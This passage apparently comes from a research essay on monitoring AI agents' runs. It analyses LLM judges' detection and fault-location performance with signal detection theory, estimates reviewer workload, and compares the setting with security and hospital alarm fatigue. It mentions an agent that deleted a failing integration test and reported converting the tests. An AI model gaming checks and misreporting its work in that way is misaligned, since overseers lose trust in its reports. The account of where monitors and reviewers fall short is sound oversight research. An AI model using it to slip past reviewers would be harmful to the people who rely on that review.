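The judges' sensitivities all lie between 0.5 and 0.8, while their criteria range from −0.5 to +0.7, so the judges differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm. Rahman and colleagues noticed this bias, and describe GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as opposite extremes, but their figures don't show how little sensitivity any of the judges has. Stanislaw and Todorov recall a similar puzzle from the 1940s, when radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This turned out to be partly because their thresholds differed.

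F1, the score that Rahman and colleagues use to rank detection, rewards a low threshold on this benchmark. Flagging every run gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 51%, for an F1 of 67.5%. GPT-5.5, the best judge, reaches 69.9%, and the other five judges score below 67.5%. On the computer-use runs, three quarters of which contain a mistake, flagging everything gives an F1 of 85.7%, and the best judge reaches 88.2%. The judges were more sensitive there, with a $d'$ between about 0.7 and 1.4, but they flagged between half and four fifths of the mistake-free runs.

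At the invented company, GPT-5.5 with these software rates would flag about 5,500 of the 10,000 daily runs, and roughly one in 330 of those alarms would be true. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about 1,700, and roughly one in 270 would be true. Picking a run at random would find a bad one 1 time in 500. These figures are a reason for caution about using benchmark scores, but they don't predict how a monitor built to catch serious misbehaviour would perform, since it might do much better than a judge looking for any first mistake.

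Rahman and colleagues say that telling whether a run went wrong is "far easier" than telling where, comparing an F1 of 69.9% for detection with an exact-location score of 26.8%. But someone who has read nothing can get 67.5% on detection, while naming a random step in a 28-step run succeeds about 4% of the time. The judges beat these baselines by more on location than on detection. F1 and exact-location scores are in different units, though, so the comparison can't show which task is harder.

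### Hit rates that credit a monitor with too much

A hit rate reported alone can be even more misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles every refund request correctly in six steps. A program then created faulty runs by changing one thing in a correct run, for example by issuing the refund without checking the customer's eligibility. Each faulty run was therefore identical to a correct run up to the fault. The test set had 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, and 100 correct ones.

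One judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run as for its clean parent and could not tell the two apart. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault.

The judge was reacting to the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in an ordinary full-price refund, and none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had correctly escalated certain ineligible requests. Faults that can only occur where a refund is due got high hit rates because the judge tended to flag refunds anyway. When Mohammadi ran the same judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the hit rates on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%. The judge's input had not changed,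 and it still could not detect these faults.

Mohammadi's remedy is to report paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. It is zero for these four faults. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't fully separate sensitivity from threshold. Paired discrimination is therefore a poor way to rank two good monitors with different thresholds, but it can identify a monitor that can't tell faulty runs from clean ones.

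The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But a monitor with no false alarms in 100 clean runs could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At the company, that would be around 360 false alarms a day. Where problems are rare, a test set needs many more than 100 clean runs to give a reliable false-alarm rate.

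Sensitivity also depends on the problem. In one kind of fault, the agent's reply ended with an invented promise. The step-checking judge caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A single $d'$ for the whole test would hide this difference.

A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 was still 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty. Its alarms didn't help separate faulty runs from clean ones, but it identified the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Zhang and Beheshti found something similar in clinical notes. With a monitor like this, the company would do better to ignore the verdict, find the bad runs some other way, and then use the monitor to locate the faults.

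### Adding the location to the theory

A monitor that has to name a step makes many judgments per run. The company's agents take 400,000 steps a day. If each bad run contains one bad step, the base rate drops from 1 in 500 runs to 1 in 20,000 steps. A false-alarm rate of 2% per step would mean 8,000 false alarms a day. Keeping false alarms at 200 a day would require a rate of about 0.05% per step. Axelsson had already identified the unit of analysis as an open question for intrusion detection.

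Radiologists have to locate a tumour as well as decide whether there is one, so researchers in their field extended the ROC curve to measure both. An ordinary ROC curve counts a hit whenever a radiologist calls an image with a tumour abnormal, even if they were looking at a harmless shadow elsewhere in the image. The localization ROC curve counts a hit only if the marked location is also close enough to the real one (Lin and Gifford, 2026, *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*). The equivalent curve for a monitor would plot the share of bad runs that it flags and in which it correctly locates the problem against the share of sound runs it flags.

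A simple model connects the two curves. The monitor scores every step separately, the highest score in the run becomes the run's score, and the step that earned it becomes the location. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* uses the same rule to look for a lesion at four candidate sites in an image. Suppose the scores are independent, sound steps average 0, the one faulty step averages $d'$, and all have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the faulty step scores highest among $M$ steps is

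$$P_M = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi(x-d')$ is the probability density of the faulty step scoring $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{M-1}$ is the chance that all the sound steps score lower. The integral adds up their product over every possible $x$. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) tabulates the integral, and *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives an approximation accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

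With a $d'$ of 2, the faulty step gets the highest score 92% of the time when there are 2 steps, but only 45% of the time when there are 40. With a $d'$ of 1, the figures are 76% and 15%. The monitor distinguishes faulty steps from sound ones equally well at both lengths, but the longer run has 39 sound steps, any of which might score higher than the faulty one by chance. To give the faulty step the highest score in 90% of 40-step runs, a monitor would need a $d'$ of about 3.6 for each step.

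Having to search also makes it harder to tell whether anything is wrong. In the 40-step run, a sensitivity of 2 per step is equivalent to only about 0.6 for the whole run, because the highest of 40 scores is usually high even when every step is sound. People also lose sensitivity when they have to search. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, observers had an average $d'$ of 2.17 when a cue showed them where a target might appear, and 1.22 when it could be in any of 19 places.

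The threshold affects how much the reviewer can trust the location. In the same model, with a $d'$ of 2 per step, a strict threshold that flags 2% of sound runs catches only 12% of bad runs, but the top step is the faulty one in 84% of the bad runs it catches. If the company lowers the threshold until every run is flagged, the top step is the faulty one in 45% of bad runs. A company could therefore show the step number only on its highest-scoring alarms.

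Observers' performance on real images fits this kind of model surprisingly well. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* (1975) used observers' ordinary ROC curves to predict how well they would do when they also had to locate the target, and experiments confirmed the predictions. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1975), in *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals*, treated an X-ray as many small regions that the observer examines independently. They asked three radiologists and three medical physicists to examine X-rays that could contain zero, one or two images of a 2-millimetre plastic bead. Each person's results on the one-bead task predicted their results on the harder one quite well, though Metz and colleagues had no formal test of the fit.

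This gives a fairer way to compare detection with location on TRAVERSE. If GPT-5.5 worked like the signal detection model, its hit and false-alarm rates on software would require a $d'$ of roughly 2.1 or 2.2 per step in a 28-step run. It should then have found the right step in a little over half of the faulty runs, but it did so in 22%. So Rahman and colleagues may well be right that detection is easier than location for these judges, although their comparison doesn't establish it.

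The shortfall can arise even if the judge is not confused about where things happened, because each later mistake that the first one causes gives the judge another chance to flag the run, while only the first counts as the right location. Mohammadi's runs had six steps and one inserted fault. When the larger step-checking judge detected a fault in a step the agent had actually taken, it named the correct step 209 times out of 209. The model predicts good results under these conditions, though Mohammadi's faults may also have been easier to recognise.

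When a run has many errors, like the 7.6 per failed run in *TRAJDEBUG*, a monitor may reasonably mark several steps. The free-response ROC curve allows for this. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of CT scans, defines it as a plot of the share of real abnormalities that an observer marks against the average number of false marks per case. A case can have any number of false marks, so the horizontal axis has no upper limit. For a reviewer, false marks per run is probably the more useful figure, since each one is a step read unnecessarily.

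### What an ideal reviewer would do with a step number

Signal A is at least as informative as signal B if someone who has A could produce B by erasing or scrambling part of A, without knowing the truth. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that this is the case exactly when an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B in every decision, whatever the base rate and the stakes.

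An alarm with a step number meets this condition, because anyone can turn it into an alarm without one by deleting the number. An ideal reviewer therefore never does worse with the number than without it, even if the number is often wrong. Suppose a 40-step run contains one faulty step, equally likely to be anywhere, and the reviewer will recognise it on reading it. Finding it by reading in any fixed order takes 20.5 steps on average. If the monitor names the right step 30% of the time, which is typical of the TRAVERSE judges' true alarms on software, checking that step first and then reading the others lowers the average to 15. If the monitor picks its step at random, the average stays at 20.5.

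The ideal reviewer may gain nothing either. For the decision to hold back tonight's release, the number is worth exactly zero.

Blackwell's result applies only if the alarms stay the same, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, asking for evidence changed them. Suppose that asking for a step number raises the company's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. Deleting the step number would then no longer recover the original alarm, and neither monitor would be better for every purpose. The person who holds back releases would prefer the monitor with fewer false alarms, while the engineer who makes repairs might prefer the one that names a step.

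Human reviewers also differ from the ideal one, who knows the base rate and weighs it properly. Axelsson describes a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprised Axelsson too. A reviewer who ignores the base rate will treat an alarm with an 8% chance of being correct as nearly certain, or stop trusting the monitor when most of its alarms turn out to be false.

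The ideal reviewer also knows how often the step number is right, and keeps reading as carefully after finding nothing at that step. A person might stop reading, and a wrong number would then do harm that Blackwell's theorem rules out for the ideal reviewer. People also don't keep a steady threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they get worse at telling good items from bad. A reviewer's threshold could easily shift the same way while working through 218 alarms, about 200 of them false.

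## What does it cost to check an alarm without a location?

The reviewer at the payment company has a score of 0.91, a 40-step run and no step number. Research on visual search offers a simple model of how the reviewer might look for the problem. In these studies, people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. The self-terminating search model assumes that they examine one item at a time and stop when they find the target. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) used this model to predict that an alarm without a location, such as a warning that a bag contains a weapon, should not help a screener find the weapon much faster, because the screener still has to search the bag.

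### Reading from the first step

Suppose a run of $n$ steps contains one problem, equally likely to be at any step. A reviewer who reads in order and stops at the problem will read, on average,

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

steps. If the run is sound, the reviewer never reaches a reason to stop and has to read all $n$. Clearing a false alarm therefore takes almost twice as long as confirming a true one.

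The invented company's reviewers read one step a minute, so a 40-step run takes them 20.5 minutes on average to check after a true alarm and 40 minutes after a false one. Each day, the 18 true alarms take about 6 hours and the 200 or so false ones about 133. That makes 139 hours of reading, or more than 17 people reading for eight hours each. The company spends 7.7 hours for each problem it finds, and 96% of the reading time goes to runs without a problem.

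If $p$ is the predictive value, then

$$\text{minutes per problem found} = \frac{n+1}{2} + n\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The left term is the time spent reading the bad run, and the right term is the time spent on the false alarms that come with it. At the company, false alarms account for 444 of the 464 minutes. About two thirds of the alarms from Liu and colleagues' detector were true on its test set. With that detector, the total for 40-step runs would be 41 minutes, half of it spent on false alarms.

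Without a monitor, reading all 10,000 runs would take about 6,700 hours a day, or 333 hours per problem. The bare score cuts that by a factor of 43, to 7.7 hours per problem, although two of the day's 20 problems never raise an alarm.

### What a seven-step window would save

Suppose each alarm also marks a window of seven steps, and in bad runs that window contains the problem half the time. GPT-5.5 did roughly this well on the software runs in TRAVERSE. How much work this saves reviewers depends on what they do when they see no problem in the window.

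| How reviewers check the alarms | Hours a day | Problems found | Hours per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in order, no window | 139 | 18 | 7.7 |
| Read only the window | 25 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Read the window, then the rest if it is clean | 137 | 18 | 7.6 |

Reading only the window saves 82% of the review time but misses half of the problems that the monitor caught. If the reviewer reads on whenever the window is clean, they find all 18 problems but save only two hours a day. That saving comes from the 18 bad runs, where the window shortens the average search from 20.5 minutes to 14. In the 200 sound runs, the window is always clean, so the reviewer always has to read the rest.

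Even a window that contained the problem in every bad run would not help reviewers much if they still read on after finding it clean. They would need 134 hours a day. If they closed the case instead, they would need about 25 hours a day and would still find all 18 problems. Most of the value of a location therefore comes from letting reviewers close a case when they find nothing there. If the window contains the problem in only half of bad runs, a clean result lowers the chance that the run is bad from one in 12 to one in 23, which may still be too high for payment software.

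The company can also weigh how much the remaining problems matter against the time needed to find them. Reading the windows finds nine problems, at 2.8 hours each. Finding the other nine means reading the other 33 steps of every run with a clean window, which takes 112 hours, or 12.5 hours per problem. A company might gladly spend that long to catch a fault that charges customers twice, but not to catch a misleading comment in the code.

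These figures assume that each bad run has one problem, that problems are spread evenly over the steps, and that reviewers recognise every problem they read. The even spread makes little difference to the total time. If every problem came at step 10, reading in order would still take 136 hours a day, because the sound runs would take as long as before. The results depend more on how many problems reviewers recognise. If they recognised only 80% of the problems they read, they would spend 140 hours a day to find about 14 problems, or 9.7 hours per problem instead of 7.7. The minute per step is a guess, but changing it would scale all the times equally and would not change the percentages.

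### Reviewers who stop early

The model also assumes that reviewers read sound runs to the end. Some search times are consistent with that. In a control experiment in Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, students searched 24 small rings, each with a gap, for one with the gap at the top. They took 6.2 seconds on average when it was there and 11.9 seconds when it was not, close to the two-to-one ratio the model predicts. Researchers once took such ratios as evidence that people check everything before they answer "absent", but later studies cast doubt on both the ratio and the conclusion. The students in this experiment also missed 22% of the targets, which a complete and careful search would have found.

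A more realistic model gives each searcher a quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and answer "absent". In one influential version, people quit a little sooner after each correct "absent" and much later after learning that they missed something. But a baggage screener or radiologist seldom learns about a miss. To find out what sets the threshold without feedback, Becker and colleagues tracked students' eye movements and made the target appear near where each student was looking, after two seconds in one block of trials and after four in another. When targets took about 1.8 seconds longer to find, the students searched target-free displays for about 0.7 seconds longer. A reviewer who found the last few problems by step 8 could therefore give up too early on a run whose problem is at step 35.

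Time pressure has a similar effect. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, 45 novices uncovered X-ray images piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they inspected. Participants with 5 seconds per bag uncovered less of the weapon-free bags than participants with 10 seconds, and they were worse at detecting weapons. A hurried reviewer could save the most time on cases with no problem, but doesn't know in advance which cases those are.

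People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many of these misses happen because the searcher never looks at the target, but showing people where they had looked did not improve their performance.

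The company's reviewers read only flagged runs, of which one in 12, or 8%, are bad, compared with 0.2% of all runs. Even 8% is low by the standards of these experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed at least 40% of targets in some studies in which at most 10% of displays had one. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection varied with the logarithm of how often a target appeared, and was extremely poor for the rarest items. So even an alarm without a location might make reviewers more likely to notice a problem when they reach it, because it raises the share of bad runs among those they read from 0.2% to 8%.

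*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift toward "absent" was larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A company's reviewers rarely get such feedback, so they may shift less than people in the laboratory. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results went unpublished.

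Researchers still disagree about why rare targets go unnoticed. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Those with rare targets missed more of them and were quicker to answer "absent". In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for the bulk of the extra misses. It can't explain the quicker answers, though, since people took longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered.

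In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many misses were hasty responses that searchers corrected when given the chance. That is encouraging for reviewers, who can return to an earlier step and aren't pressing a key every few seconds. Mind wandering seems the greater danger in a 40-minute read. All of these experiments used pictures or simple shapes, so a company can't use them to estimate what share of problems its reviewers will miss in a text log.

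Early stopping is also hard for a manager to detect. If the company's reviewers give up on any run that looks clean after 20 steps, their reading time falls from 139 hours a day to 71, and they find 9 problems instead of 18. They spend 7.9 hours per problem found, almost the same as before. A manager who tracks that figure would see the team clearing its alarms in half the time with little change in hours per problem, and would have no sign that reviewers had missed nine problems in runs they had started reading.

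According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one group of researchers tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, and only one improved detection. That remedy was to insert bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also raised false alarms. A company could similarly mix in runs with known problems, which would at least let it measure how many its reviewers miss, but it would have to pay for the extra reading.

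### How developers review agents

Few developers seem to read an agent's work as the model assumes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents every day. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They did most of their checking after the agent had finished, often relying on substitutes for reading. Some approved the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted the code if it passed its tests, or skimmed the summary and the list of changes. When they worked in an unfamiliar programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent because they had little basis for doing otherwise.

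These shortcuts are quick, but they would miss some of the problems that a monitor is meant to catch. Checking the remaining tests and skimming the summary would not have exposed the agent that removed a failing integration test and reported that it had converted the tests. A developer who receives a suspicion score for that run and does the usual checks will probably decide that the alarm was false.

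How much the developers read depended on what the code was for. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved "every single line", because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Several found agents' code slow to read because they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

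The developers also had to review the code again whenever the agent fixed something, because the fix might have changed other parts. The search model does not count this extra review. If checking a repair takes as long as reading a 40-step run, the company's 18 confirmed problems add 12 hours of reading a day.

Some developers already acted on warnings without a location, taking an unusually long session as a sign that the agent was losing track of the task. One had found that redirecting an agent mid-task seldom worked, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting requires no search, so it can easily take less effort than 40 minutes of reading when a run takes little time or money to repeat and has not yet changed anything outside its workspace. By contrast, the developers used failed tests to decide which parts of the code to examine, as they would use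 an alarm with a location.

Dhanorkar and colleagues work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers. These developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so reading everything has probably become less practical since the interviews. More developers may also have to watch long runs in progress, where the idea of quitting early applies less well. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, point out that someone who continuously watches a changing display has no separate searches to quit.

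### Security analysts and alarms without a reason

Computer security teams have spent years checking alarms that come without an explanation. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes a "semantic gap" between what an anomaly detector reports and what it means to the person running the network. Someone still has to work out whether the unusual traffic is an attack, a misconfigured printer or a new customer. An AI agent's run takes longer to search for the same reason. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of problem to look for has to check every step for several kinds of problem, and a minute a step may not be enough.

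Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Some commercial tools gave an alarm only a one-sentence description and didn't disclose the detection rule. Analysts then had to look up the name of the rule, or inspect the raw network data and guess what had triggered the alarm. If the traffic was encrypted, they couldn't read it. One analyst said that without the content that had matched the rule, "you're pretty blind". Analysts could end up taking no action on such alarms because nobody could confirm that anything bad had happened. Another analyst had lost respect for tools that gave no reason for their alarms.

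The "99%" in the title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false but that staff still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these to benign triggers, in which the tool detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. An analyst who sees the matching words can dismiss that alarm in seconds, while one who sees only "possible database attack" has to investigate. False alarms also take up nearly all of the time in the company's example, so evidence that helps a reviewer dismiss them quickly could save more time than evidence that speeds up the true ones.

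Other alarms take a lot of work to check even when the analyst knows exactly what triggered them. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. Another spent time on a burst of unfamiliar traffic that came from a security tool its own organisation had just installed without telling the team. Similarly, if a monitor correctly marks the step where an AI agent deleted a test, the reviewer may still have to find out whether somebody had asked for the deletion.

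The analysts put more trust in alarms that they had designed themselves for a particular network and that combined several sources of evidence. They knew what those alarms meant. A company could do the same by writing a few narrow rules for its agents, such as one that flags any deletion of a test file. Each alarm would come with a location and a reason, but the rules would miss any problem nobody had anticipated.

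In a more recent study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees had to decide whether each alarm indicated a real security problem and explain why. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification.

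Experienced staff may recognise patterns that they can't put into words. But when most alarms are false, accuracy alone is weak evidence of skill. At the invented company, a reviewer who called every alarm false without reading anything would be right 92% of the time but find none of the 18 problems.

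## What do hospitals show about people who receive too many alarms?

For decades, most of the alarms that intensive care nurses hear have required no action. People who receive many such alarms come to respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Safety bodies rank it among the main hazards of hospital technology, although the evidence is thinner than that ranking suggests. The hospital evidence is still useful for considering how 218 alarms a day, about 200 of them false, might affect a company's reviewers.

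### Three faults in a bedside alarm

A bedside monitor picks up the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the body and measures blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen. An alarm goes off when a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds, when a program detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when the equipment has a problem, such as a loose electrode (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*).

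Such an alarm can be unhelpful to the nurse in three ways. It may be false, as when a patient brushing their teeth shakes the electrodes and the monitor sounds an alarm for a lethal rhythm. A better detection program would prevent this. The alarm may also be true but need no action, because the heart raced for a few beats and then settled. A wider limit or a short delay would prevent that kind of alarm. Or the nurse may be unable to tell which device or patient the sound comes from, in which case a more distinctive sound or a clearer display would help.

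Many alarms are correct but need no response, though writers on the subject often count them as false. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients in a children's hospital and judged whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. A valid alarm correctly identified the child's physical state. An actionable alarm was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a child's condition were valid, but only 13% were actionable. For heart rate alone, the figures were 95% and 1%. On an ordinary ward, 39% of all alarms about a child's condition were valid and 1% were actionable.

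An AI monitor's alarm is needless in the same way when it correctly reports a deletion that somebody had asked for.

### Where "80 to 99%" comes from

In one of the largest counts of hospital alarms, Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 intensive-care beds of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days in 2013. The monitors raised 2.56 million alarms for 461 adults. Most were silent messages on a screen, because the hospital allowed a sound only for alarms it considered clinically important. Even so, 381,560 alarms sounded, or 187 per bed per day.

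Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They looked at all seven electrical traces that the monitor records, and at blood pressure and oxygen when they needed to. They found that 89% of the alarms were false. One patient, whose heart gave a weak signal on most of the traces, produced 45% of all the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. The share that were false ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

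Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Treatment guidelines call for drugs against ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for this rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. The rhythm lasted that long in 12 of them. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died. A nurse could correctly learn from experience that these alarms rarely matter and still need to answer those 12.

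In the 1990s, a researcher named Lawless had the staff of a children's intensive care unit record 2,176 alarms over seven days. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) reports that 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

Fernandes and colleagues also repeat the best-known figure in this field, that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Sources differ on both the range and what it measures. A 2013 Joint Commission alert put the share of alarms that need no clinical intervention at 85% to 99%, according to *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* in Becker's ASC Review. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, gives the same range for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant".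 Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015) give 86% to 99.5% in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* and call all of those alarms false. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 87% of alarms needed no action but only 24% were invalid, so calling the whole 87% false would overstate the false alarms more than threefold.

All of these counts start from alarms that went off. They can therefore give a predictive value, but not a hit rate.

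### The 566 deaths

Articles on alarm fatigue often mention 566 deaths. The number comes from a 2013 alert by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. It counts alarm-related deaths reported over five and a half years, from January 2005 to June 2010, to MAUDE, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of problems with medical devices. Some sources that repeat the figure give a shorter period. The Joint Commission's press release, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), gives "more than 560" deaths over four years, and KFF Health News' *Got alarm fatigue?* dates them to 2005 to 2008.

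The total varies by a factor of 2.6 depending on who counts. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, wrote that the FDA had received 216 manufacturers' reports of alarm-related deaths in the same five and a half years. GE HealthCare, which makes monitors, traces the 216 to a Boston Globe analysis of the FDA's data, done with ECRI's help.

A count from Pennsylvania shows how such a difference can arise. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes a search of the state's reports of patient deaths for words such as "alarm", "monitor" and "telemetry", together with the name of a monitored unit. The search returned 187 reports, but ECRI counts 35 deaths in Pennsylvania that involved alarm problems. A report can mention an alarm that worked properly, so someone has to read each report to decide whether an alarm problem was involved.

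Such reports prove that patients have died after something went wrong with an alarm. They can't show how often this happens, because reporting is incomplete and nobody knows how many alarms the hospitals had. According to the Joint Commission, industry experts consider the count of 566 alarm-related deaths too low. The count also isn't limited to deaths from alarm fatigue, since "alarm-related" can also cover a monitor that somebody switched off or set wrongly.

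Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death received wide publicity in 2010. The monitor raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Do nurses slow down?

Bonafide and colleagues tested whether nurses respond more slowly to an alarm shortly after receiving many needless ones. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and selected alarms that could signal an emergency and went off when no clinician was in the room. For each, they counted the alarms from the same child in the previous two hours that had needed no action, and timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of the alarms and to 90%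 of them.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: 90% | Ward: half | Ward: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 needless alarms as after fewer than 30, but that row is based on only 27 alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, and the slowdown came from a minority of alarms that went unanswered for around an hour. In both places, the lowest group differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between the middle and highest groups was not significant.

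Alarm fatigue could explain these results, but so could other things. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may be busier than usual. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness, and they present the finding as preliminary. Their measure also can't distinguish fatigue from learning, because they counted alarms from the same child. A nurse who had seen 80 of those alarms require no action had good reason to expect that the next one wouldn't either.

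The ward nurses' phones showed only the room number and the word "monitor", not the reason for the alarm. The company's reviewers get similar alerts, with a run number but no reason. The study didn't compare the nurses' messages with more informative ones, so it can't show whether the lack of detail slowed the nurses down.

The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, about one in 235, and half of all alarms went 10.4 minutes or more without a response. The average response to the alarms that mattered took less than a minute. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* says this suggests the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important.

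That reading may be a little generous. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment, and a nurse who arrives within a minute is more likely to be able to treat something than one who arrives after the problem has passed. If the later study used the same definition, fast responses would have made more alarms count as actionable. But this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap between one minute and ten.

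Other results from the same videos suggest that both fatigue and judgment affect how quickly nurses respond. McKnight's reports that the typical response time rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth, as expected if nurses tire. Nurses also responded more slowly when a family member was in the room, perhaps because a parent can call for help.

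The Dutch study *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) recorded ten premature babies in private rooms for about 2,400 hours and surveyed 56 nurses. When a critical alarm went off with no nurse in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. But the nurses had usually first checked the device they carried, looked up the baby's waveforms on a screen elsewhere on the unit, and considered what they knew about the baby. Only 23% said they went straight to the room.

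The odds that a nurse would visit were about one and a half times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, and about a third as high for a ventilator alarm as for low oxygen. The odds were also higher for longer alarms and for babies with acute problems such as a blood infection. They were lower for babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom need a response. So the nurses used both the alarm and other information to decide which alarms to answer.

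### The cry-wolf effect

Laboratory studies can separate learning from tiredness because the experimenter controls how often an alarm is true. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Fernandes and colleagues report a similar pattern in hospitals, where nurses who believe that 10% of alarms are true respond to about 10% of them. Psychologists call the general loss of response the cry-wolf effect.

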